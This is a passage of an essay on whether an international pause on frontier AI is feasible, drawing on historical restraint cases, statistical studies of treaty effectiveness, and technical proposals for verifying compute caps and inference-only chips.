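The treaty is a counterexample to the claim that rivals in a race never hold back, but not to the claim about quick and overwhelming advantages, because no country could have gained one quickly with battleships. It is also uncertain how much difference the treaty made. Congress was reluctant to pay for the American programme and Britain was deep in debt, so both countries would probably have built less than they planned even without a treaty. But they would have had trouble cutting back while Japan kept building.

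### Pauses in genetics

Scientists have sometimes paused research without a treaty. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes one case. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. In 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a worldwide, voluntary moratorium on certain experiments until scientists understood the risks better.

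About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Most were scientists, and the rest included lawyers, officials and journalists. They agreed that the research should resume under safety restrictions, which then became part of American guidelines. The pause had lasted less than a year. Berg later wrote that academic and industrial laboratories everywhere had observed it.

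The pause required little sacrifice because few laboratories could do the work, commercial products were years away, and everyone expected to start again soon. Berg also could not have known what happened in secret military laboratories. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus, although their government had already decided to use genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme. Vermeer deliberately leaves biological weapons out of the comparison and so classifies this research as not dual-use, which makes the Asilomar pause look like a more complete success than it was.

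A newer technique, CRISPR-Cas9, lets scientists edit DNA much more precisely, including in embryos, where the changes would pass to later generations. Scientists soon called for a moratorium on using it to make babies. In 2018 a Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, announced that he had done so anyway, to make the children resistant to HIV. Some colleagues had known of his plans and did not stop him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Scientists again proposed a global moratorium in 2019, but this time many leading researchers opposed it. The American national academies and the World Health Organization later recommended conditions for such work without strictly endorsing a moratorium.

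Vermeer attributes the difference to the size and unity of the field. In 1975 a small group had to agree on technical questions about safety. By 2018 there were far more researchers, more money was at stake, and the dispute was partly about ethics. He concludes that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed unless people first agree on the risks.

Countries have held back from human cloning even though they couldn't agree on a treaty. Talks at the United Nations broke down over whether to also ban cloning for medical research, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning by national law. Grace thinks that cloning could make a country more competitive and that countries avoid it without explicit coordination. But as Barnett and colleagues object, any benefit would take decades to arrive, so cloning is a poor test of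 whether states can resist a quick advantage. It is a better test of Grace's broader point that a shared sense of what is unacceptable can restrain people without a treaty or inspectors.

Besides genetic engineering, Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet and encryption, which he chose because influential people already use them as models. He finds that governments control physical things much better than knowledge or software. American export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption, but the foreigners who most wanted it obtained it anyway. He therefore thinks controls like those on nuclear material could suit AI only while dangerous systems need expensive hardware that governments can track. If ordinary computers become sufficient, he expects norms among researchers, like those in genetics, to work better than such controls.

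### Sorting the cases by what people gave up

Collections of successes can have a different bias from the one Maas describes, because they will include many technologies that were easy to restrain. Suppose people try to stop 1,000 technologies, of which 900 offer a small advantage and 100 a great one. If they stop half of the minor technologies and 5 per cent of the major ones, they will have 455 successes, only five of them major. The overall success rate is then 45.5 per cent, about nine times the rate for the major technologies. Adding forgotten cases would not correct this bias unless they included major technologies.

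Fatalists can make the opposite mistake by deciding that a technology was unimportant because people gave it up, as Drago complains. A fairer test is what people at the time thought they were giving up.

| Technology | Advantage that people saw at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Large, but slow to build and easy to count | Five rivals limited them from 1922 to 1936 |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, bombing of cities | Large and immediate in wartime | Restraint collapsed |
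| Strong encryption | Large for businesses and users | Export controls collapsed |
| Poison gas in battle | Moderate, and the enemy could reply in kind | Most states refrained |
| American nuclear power | Large, but other fuels could do the job | New construction almost stopped for decades |
| Geoengineering | Possibly very large, but shared with other countries | Opposition prevented most research |
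| Recombinant DNA | Large, but years away | Scientists paused for months, then resumed under rules |
| Human cloning, heritable gene editing | Small, uncertain or decades away | Almost nobody has tried |
| Ten-gigaton bomb | Doubtful, since smaller bombs could already destroy a city | Nobody built it |

People gave up things of great value, such as cheap electricity and faster vaccines, which is evidence against the view that economic incentives alone make a technology unstoppable. In most of these cases, however, the person or country that held back had no reason to fear a rival who didn't. Restraint did not last where rivals had that fear and the advantage was immediate, as with submarines and bombers in wartime. Battleships are the only entry in which racing rivals agreed to give up a large advantage, and they accepted a temporary limit rather than a halt. These labels are rough judgements,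 and a different collection might contain a better counterexample.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases and the web and found 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They all draw on the same history, so together they count as one case. Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe raise the problem of relying on a single history in their own study. She argues that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings from failures like the Baruch Plan, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. None of these uses shows how likely a halt is.

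### How restrictions end

Advocates of an AI pause usually want it to last until developers can continue safely, so an agreement would need criteria for deciding when that is. Finke surveyed earlier agreements on warships, nuclear weapons, missile defences, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none sets criteria for ending its restrictions entirely. They mainly set out how a country can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to withdraw from the treaty limiting missile defences.

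The lack of an end condition did little harm where nobody expected the banned technology to become safe. The parties to the biological weapons ban, for example, do not need to know when they may resume making anthrax bombs. But AI could bring large benefits as well as dangers, and governments that disagree about the dangers will also disagree about when they have passed. The Asilomar pause did have an end condition, since the scientists had agreed to stop only until they understood the risks better, but they were a small group with a narrow question.

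Finke compares several ways to end a limit on the compute used for training. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not want to be bound by its verdict. Any precise technical test would give companies a reason to satisfy its wording without making their systems safer.

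Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is around four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. But the same clause would let a member prepare in secret, give notice and resume the race four months later. By comparison, the signatories of the Washington treaty had two years to prepare for its end.

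## Statistical studies of treaties

Political scientists have tried to avoid the bias in hand-picked lists of cases by collecting data on many countries over many years and estimating what a treaty changed. Their main difficulty is that they can see what a member did, but not what it would have done if it hadn't joined.

### Why high compliance proves little

In the early 1990s several scholars argued that states keep most of their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. They blamed most breaches on vague wording or weak administration rather than deliberate cheating. If they were right, fatalists about an AI race are wrong to expect states to defect from an agreement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign. They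 give the example of a school board member who finds that orchestras make few mistakes even after losing 75 per cent of their rehearsals, when the orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

A compliance rate therefore means little without the depth of cooperation, which Downs and his co-authors define as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. Deeper cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the benefits of cooperating, so they need harsher punishment. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of high tariffs can enforce a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent high tariffs can't enforce a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

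Many treaties were shallow. SALT II, for example, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. A plan to clean up the Mediterranean won general agreement by leaving out any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that the INF Treaty and START required much deeper cuts, though neither had enforcement provisions. But the Soviet Union was changing so quickly at the time that nobody can say how many weapons it would have kept without the treaties.

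Their best example of what enforcement can do is oil pollution at sea. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that seawater would no longer mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet nearly every owner installed them. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

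Downs and colleagues think that new technology, changing prices, political change at home and new ideas have together done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. But they argue that governments know much less about how to bring about such changes than about how to punish a breach.

### When willing states join

Selection bias can make even a demanding treaty look more effective than it is. Suppose 200 countries consider a treaty against some activity and half of them join.

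| | Would refrain, treaty or no treaty | Would go ahead, treaty or no treaty | Share complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 members | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 non-members | 40 | 60 | 40% |

Members comply more than twice as often as non-members, but the treaty has no effect. If governments abolished it, the same 130 countries would refrain and the same 70 would go ahead.

The gap in compliance between members and non-members is the sum of the treaty's effect on its members and the difference that would have existed without it. Here the effect is zero and the difference is 50 percentage points. If the treaty had instead persuaded 20 of the 90 compliant members, 70 per cent of the members would have refrained without it, so the effect would be 20 points and the existing difference 30. The compliance rates would still be 90 and 40 per cent, so the rates alone can't show whether a treaty is useless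 or fairly good.

### The dispute over a currency rule

Political scientists have debated this problem longest in a case unrelated to arms control. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict the exchange of currency for trade and other everyday international payments. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, governments that had accepted the article had restrictions in 26 per cent of yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for those that had not. This gap of 50 percentage points is the same as in the invented example.

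Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, allowed for measurable differences between the two groups, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans. She estimated that acceptance made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She attributed this to reputation, arguing that a government loses more credibility by reversing its policy if it has made a legal promise to the markets.

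von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. In the four years or so before signing, the share of countries with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. A government newly converted to free markets might lift its restrictions and then sign, and no economic statistic records such a conversion.

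Her method estimates the decisions to sign and to restrict together. If governments that are more likely to sign than the measured factors predict are also less likely to restrict than predicted, an unmeasured factor probably influences both. She found this pattern among the signatories. After correcting for it, she estimated that signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions in its first year without them, and had almost no effect after that. In her interpretation, the treaty mainly screens out unreliable governments, because joining is too burdensome for them.

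Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. A government that intends to comply may still be tempted to break the treaty later, and its promise may then hold it back. The treaty may also have caused some of the good behaviour before signing, if governments were preparing to join. They also showed that removing the selection correction from von Stein's model changed the estimates only modestly, from 9.8 to 13.7 points for countries that had restrictions the year before. Most of the drop from 27 points came from her other modelling choices, mainly how she accounted for the time since a country last had restrictions.

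They then tried matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. They looked at 66 countries from four years before signing to one year after. For 42 to 47 of these, they found a partner with the same record of restrictions over the first four years and similar values on most other measures, including signs of a general wish to open the economy. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1. Matching also can't correct for anything the researchers did not measure.

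Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, reanalysed the data with a method that allows for unmeasured factors but relies less on rigid assumptions than von Stein's. They concluded that both sides were partly right, because the treaty both screened its members and constrained them. They found the constraint to be smaller but longer-lasting than Simmons had first estimated.

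A treaty with no formal penalties probably did change behaviour somewhat, although establishing this took nearly two decades of argument. This finding matters less for an AI race than the method does, because a country that breaks the currency rule mostly risks its own standing with investors and gains no lead over a rival.

### A review of 224 evaluations

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest review of treaties in general. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that it took ten years. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact quantitatively. They then combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies.

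Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security did not. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Studies associated it with worse human rights practices and more child labour, according to York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022). Mathieu Poirier, who co-wrote the review, suggests there that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic rewards, knowing they will hardly be punished for breaking them. If so, selection bias can also make a treaty look worse than it is, because many of the governments that join were going to behave badly anyway.

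The team compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or the expulsion of members, showed potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. The review's protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed policy area and enforcement among the planned comparisons, so the researchers did not choose these two after seeing the results. But governments that accept heavy penalties may be the ones that already plan to comply, in which case their intentions would explain the apparent effect of enforcement.

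The review is less informative about security than its title suggests. Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the review covers only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes SALT and New START. They also use the same mark for treaties that have not worked and for those that researchers have studied too little, so a lack of evidence can look like failure.

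There are over 250,000 treaties, and the few that researchers evaluate are not a random sample. A statistical study needs many countries, many years and a recorded outcome, so it works well for trade flows but not for an agreement among three navies. The review also combined its studies by their Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, so it shows how clearly the effect differs from zero but not how large it is. The review can therefore show that a group of treaties had no consistent effect, but not how likely the next treaty is to work.

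### Estimating the effect of the Nonproliferation Treaty

The NPT is the security agreement that researchers have studied most closely statistically. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) counted 13 earlier quantitative studies, which CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* summarises. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

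Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to improve on these studies by accounting for how governments choose which treaties to join. Lupu had earlier developed a way to estimate a government's willingness to make commitments from the treaties it has already joined, which von Stein had to treat as unmeasured. With this estimate, they could compare members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty with non-members that were about equally willing. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* outlines one reason they give: the treaty provides information about what other states are doing, which makes cheating riskier.

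This is better evidence than the members' compliance record, but it has limits that no statistical method can fully remove. A country can be willing to join treaties in general and still want a bomb. Only a few countries have sought nuclear weapons since 1970, so a handful of cases can decide the result. Nearly every country has now joined, and most of the few that stayed out built the bomb, which leaves hardly any non-members without the bomb for comparison. The subtitle of the first CSIS article raises the possibility that the question is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that the available data could never settle it.

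Comparisons of members with non-members also assume that a treaty affects only the countries that join it, whereas agreements between rivals work through what each side expects of the other. If the NPT's norm or its members' export controls encouraged restraint in Argentina and Brazil before they joined, that restraint would count as evidence against the treaty in such a comparison.

### From the typical treaty to an AI agreement

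The Montreal Protocol, sometimes cited to show that treaties work, is an outlier among environmental treaties, which have a poor record as a group. Even the typical treaty is an optimistic guide to an AI halt in one respect, because most treaties require little of their members, while a halt would require a country that expects to win the race to give up a great deal. The reasoning of Downs and colleagues implies that a halt would need much stronger enforcement than most existing treaties have.

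But the tanker rules show that an agreement's design can matter a great deal, which it shouldn't if competition made every agreement futile. The same companies operated under both rules, and they complied once inspectors could see a breach and ports could punish it. In trade, too, each government would like to protect its own producers while others open their markets. As trade agreements became more demanding, governments strengthened the penalties. Before 1995, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, but under the World Trade Organization, rulings took effect unless every member objected. A powerful member can also dismantle enforcement. The United States later blocked the appointment of appeal judges, so from December 2019 a losing country could stall a ruling by appealing.

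These examples count against the view that rivals can't bind themselves at all, but not against the fatalist's narrower claim about quick and overwhelming advantages. A country hurt by a rival's illegal tariff can raise its own tariffs the next year, and no shipping company gained power over the others by dumping oil.

Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that treaties negotiated by smaller groups tended to have more impact. This may be because, as Downs and colleagues suggest, a small group of committed states can agree on stricter rules and enforce them, while a large one often settles for what its least willing member will accept. That favours an agreement among the few countries able to build frontier AI, but only if the most important of them are willing to join. If an AI treaty merely screened for states already inclined to comply, as von Stein thinks Article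 VIII did, cautious governments would join and the most determined competitor would stay out.

A count of members is a poor measure of a treaty's strength. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, a model for rating environmental treaties, weights countries by the size of their economies. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every country except the United States has joined, scores only 0.714 out of 1 for membership. The model assumes that membership and other features of a treaty's design matter, but does not test this. For AI, the natural weight would be a country's share of the world's advanced computing power, and a treaty without the United States or China would score badly however many other countries signed.

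## Technical studies of verifying an AI agreement

Tanker owners obeyed the oil rules once inspectors could see whether a ship had separate ballast tanks. An agreement to halt or limit frontier AI would also need something inspectors can see quickly. In the repeated game, slow detection lets a cheat benefit for longer, and with AI it might also let the cheat win the race outright.

Most studies concentrate on compute. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a few chips can run it afterwards.

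### What outsiders can see

William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable current models. The data centre is larger than Central Park. Satellites can photograph a site of that size, and analysts can study its power supply. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, though the number of chips elsewhere is growing fast.

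Even fewer companies can make the chips, and a handful of factories produce nearly all the high-end ones for AI. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and it depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Each machine's shipping containers fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to an article in Mint by Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen. Fithian points out that buyers leave records too, because a business that spends $10 million on computers will tell the tax authorities rather than lose a large deduction.

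China has come closest to building its own supply chain. Fithian says it can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components, and that the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that a new American policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million Nvidia H200 chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. By October 2025 Chinese developers had begun to train some models on domestic chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). Suppliers outside China could slow a Chinese project, but they probably couldn't stop one without China's consent.

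### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are an essential ingredient that few plants can make, but examining a chip doesn't show what its owner is using it for. Businesses around the world also want AI chips for lawful purposes, so inspectors would have to track a large and growing trade.

The other difference is that weights can be copied. An inventory check can reveal that uranium has been stolen, but not that weights have been copied, because the original file stays in place. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training spreads many copies across different chips and saves more as it runs. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. South Africa dismantled its bombs and let inspectors check its records of nuclear material, but a government that had trained a dangerous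 model could not prove that it had destroyed every copy.

An AI agreement would therefore have to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, because inspectors would have little chance of containing it later. Two detailed proposals are meant to do this.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. Because they strongly want a halt, their judgement that one is feasible may be biased, but others can use the numbers in the draft to check much of their reasoning.

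The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a standard for comparison, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored chips.

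| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval, monitoring and only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The cap is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow, though people could keep using it and other existing models.

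The limit of 16 chips follows from the cap. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses. Sixteen of them running nonstop at full speed would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or four years at a more realistic half speed. Anyone trying to evade the cap faster would therefore need a large hidden site or many small ones. The draft also limits the memory of an unmonitored cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* estimates that this memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on scattered hardware.

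The draft also bans research that advances general AI capabilities or weakens verification, because capping compute is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to do more with it. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, few enough for governments to check through interviews, intelligence work and protected whistleblowers. If a state defied the agreement, members would begin with sanctions and could go on to disrupt its projects by other means.

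The plan assumes that frontier AI will keep needing thousands of specialised chips, that nobody has yet trained a catastrophically dangerous model, and that leaders will come to fear superintelligence enough to accept the sacrifices. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but concede that the political will did not exist. They also estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next competitor might take a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere.

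They raise one serious objection to their own plan, which is that a country could openly leave and resume training almost at once because the chips would still exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI.

### The hardwired pause

A working paper from early October 2026 proposes a way to lengthen that breakout time without giving up existing AI. Fithian, Holliday and more than two dozen other researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere call it a "hardwired" pause and think it could last about ten years.

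Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to inference-only chips, which would run models but restrict the operations needed to train them. Manufacturers could also design them to run only approved models, or build one model's weights into the silicon. Until enough of the new chips existed, governments would register the old ones and check that nobody was training on them, and owners would then phase the old ones out. Scientists might keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "preserves" for declared research.

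The researchers assume that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing, but not that the two trust each other. Governments would also have to find the vast majority of existing chips and strictly monitor chip factories.

According to the Mint article, how hard it would be to evade an agreement depends on the size of the training run. Someone who trained a small model on a single computer might never be caught. Training a model significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and their owner would have to convince the world the whole time that the chips were being used for something else. Fithian compares this to stealing the Louvre's whole Renaissance collection rather than the Mona Lisa. He calls the scale good news because the verification tools are still unfinished, and a crude tool may be enough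 to notice something so large.

The two plans define a dangerous breach differently. The Berkeley group's hardwired pause is meant to stop models from going well beyond the current frontier, whereas MIRI's cap lies far below it. The pause can therefore tolerate a much larger hidden cluster, but it offers less protection if models at or just below today's frontier turn out to be dangerous.

Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that leaders may lack the patience for a long pause, and that the companies that own the approved models could become privileged monopolists. They rely on the threat of future losses to deter cheating, as in the repeated game. This threat works only if a cheat can't win before the others respond.

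### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, and Barnett cites estimates from three to sixty. A fixed cap on computation therefore permits more capable models every year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, after t years the cap permits gᵗ times as much effective compute, which is the amount the original methods would have needed to reach the same capability.

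| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 |
| 3-fold | 3 | 243 | 59,049 |
| 6-fold | 6 | 7,776 | about 60 million |

If the work done per FLOP triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much after five years as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP does at the start. Sixteen unregistered chips would at first need two years to do the work of the largest legal run. After five years, they could do the same work in three days.

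Governments could lower the cap to compensate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel revise it whenever a model matches an earlier one's performance with less computation. The parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten their schedules in a similar way. But to offset five years of threefold annual gains, the panel would have to cut MIRI's cap to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than the original rules let anyone use without permission. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research.

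Efficiency gains may well slow during a halt. The historical rate comes from years when companies kept increasing their spending on chips and researchers. Developers also test whether ideas work at scale in large training runs, which the agreement would forbid. If a research ban and smaller experiments cut the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, effective compute under a fixed cap would grow less than eightfold in five years. This rate is only an illustration, because nobody has observed an AI industry under such a ban. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

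AI systems themselves could keep improving algorithms during a halt. Both proposals let people keep using existing models, and Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could make such improvements through inference alone. *AI breakout time* argues that current models already help to build their successors, so each step towards a dangerous capability takes less time than the one before. If so, the later a halt starts, the less work a cheat would have left to reach that capability, and the better the AI tools it would have for doing it.

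More computation during inference can also substitute for training. Many recent models give better answers when they work longer on a question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as the main source of new capabilities at the frontier. A cap on training doesn't restrict this extra computation, but it requires a lot of computing power, so the most dangerous uses might still need large data centres that inspectors already watch.

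Growth in hardware adds to the problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Even if both comply, their stocks of compute keep growing, so a country that cheats later can catch up with the paused frontier in less time than it could have at the start. If a country's chips double in number each year while efficiency triples, its capacity to break out grows sixfold a year, or 7,776-fold in five years. The hardwired pause would stop the number of training-capable chips from growing, but MIRI's draft would let factories keep making them for monitored sites. Neither group can promise that a halt would last a fixed time, and the Berkeley researchers say the length of theirs depends partly on how fast efficiency improves.

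### Chips that nobody has registered

Governments can control future chips more easily than they can find those already sold. Smuggled chips are missing from the usual records, and armies may refuse to open secret data centres. States that expect a ban might also stockpile chips. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, and to steer small buyers towards renting computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.

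*How to Catch a GPU*, a recent review of eight proposals for enforcing a halt, acknowledges that enforcement is difficult. *Is a pause enforceable*, a discussion of the review, quotes a passage saying that even a hidden site with the power of 10,000 or 100,000 H100s "cannot be ruled out with full confidence". The reviewers suggest that for every policy there may be a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it.

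A site with 10,000 H100s, running at half speed, would exceed MIRI's cap in less than two and a half days. It would have only a tenth as many chips as OpenAI used to train Astra, so repeating that training would take more than three years even if the chips were equally fast. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after three years the same site could train a model equivalent to Astra in about two months. How dangerous such a site would be depends on how much training a dangerous model requires, which nobody knows.

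Inspectors can't prove that no hidden chips exist, just as they couldn't prove that Iraq had no biological weapons left. But anyone hiding chips also has to power and cool them, recruit skilled staff and keep everyone quiet. They may be caught if they fail at any one of these.

### What inspectors would learn

Inspectors from a rival country who check what chips are doing might also learn trade secrets or the details of a military programme. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, and it helped leave the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes the most open arrangement, "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors could walk around AI companies and read their messages, work logs and code. The inspectors could probably detect quite subtle breaches, but they would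 also learn how the other country builds its best models, which would be valuable to anyone planning to leave the agreement.

Other methods reveal less. A network tap copies the data entering and leaving a group of chips so that inspectors can confirm what the chips did. An interconnect limit restricts how fast chips can exchange data, and MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that inspectors can check it using only the amount and rate of traffic. Inference-only chips could reveal less still, because inspectors who had verified the design and the factory would have less need to watch each customer's work.

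Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But each side already knew how to build the weapons it was counting, so an inspection revealed much less than one at a leading AI company might.

### What engineers have built

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 mechanisms for controlling chips and found that engineers had barely examined most of the hardware that policy proposals rely on. Some parts have since been tested, but no one has shown that a complete system works.

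| Task | Built or tested | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tell training from inference | Laboratory tests and prototype network taps | Reliable use in large data centres against a hostile state |
| Make inference-only chips | A chip with one small model built in | Chips that run frontier models well but are useless for training them |
| Find existing chips | Satellite images, sales and tax records | A census that rivals would both trust |
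| Confirm that weights are gone | Nothing reliable | Any method that would convince a rival |

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports one of the laboratory tests. A program used signals from the power supply to judge whether a computer was doing AI work and, if so, whether it was training or inference. The researchers first taught it with 930 recordings, then included training runs they had disguised. They tuned one of its rules so that it never mistook genuine inference in their data for training. This is useful evidence that inspectors can tell training from inference without reading anyone's files, but a government with years to prepare and a whole data centre would be much harder to catch.

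Two groups had built physical network taps by 2026, but the taps would have to meet a high standard. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes three ways such checks could substantially slow training with today's algorithms, including accounting for more than 95 per cent of what the chips compute and wiping their memory every few minutes. Its author knew of no prototype that met the threshold for any of the three.

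Inference-only chips partly exist already. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, sells a chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built into it, and claims that it produces about 17,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second for each user, 74 times as many as an H200. AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that nobody had published independent tests. Llama 3.1 8B is also far smaller than frontier models. A company would normally hesitate to buy a chip that becomes obsolete with the next model, but during a halt there would be no next frontier model.

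The rest of the industry has moved only partly in this direction. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's and Amazon's newest chips handle both training and inference. According to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, Nvidia, AMD and others now use specialised chips to generate answers, but most of these systems still use general-purpose chips to process the user's prompt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that owners could probably adapt some existing inference chips for training. It rates credible inference-only chips as moderately feasible and estimates that they would take one to four years.

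If governments wanted to halt before these tools were ready, they could switch off and disconnect the chips, then let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Barnett describes this as a last resort. It needs no new technology and exposes few secrets, but it would shut down AI services that people and businesses use, and it would do nothing about chips inspectors hadn't found.

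## Stakes, actors and speed in AI competition

Even perfect inspections would be useless if the leading countries refused to sign an agreement. Whether they sign depends heavily on what they think they would lose by stopping.

### What each side would give up

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much wealth or military power frontier AI will bring, but investors' spending gives some idea of what they hope for. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes state support. The EPA estimated the total American cost of giving up CFCs at $21 billion in 1985 dollars, or about $60 billion today.

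The other cases also involved smaller sacrifices, at least for the leading powers. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to the American arsenal, and whaling was a declining industry by 1982. Some states gave up great military power by going without nuclear weapons, but many of them had a superpower's protection.

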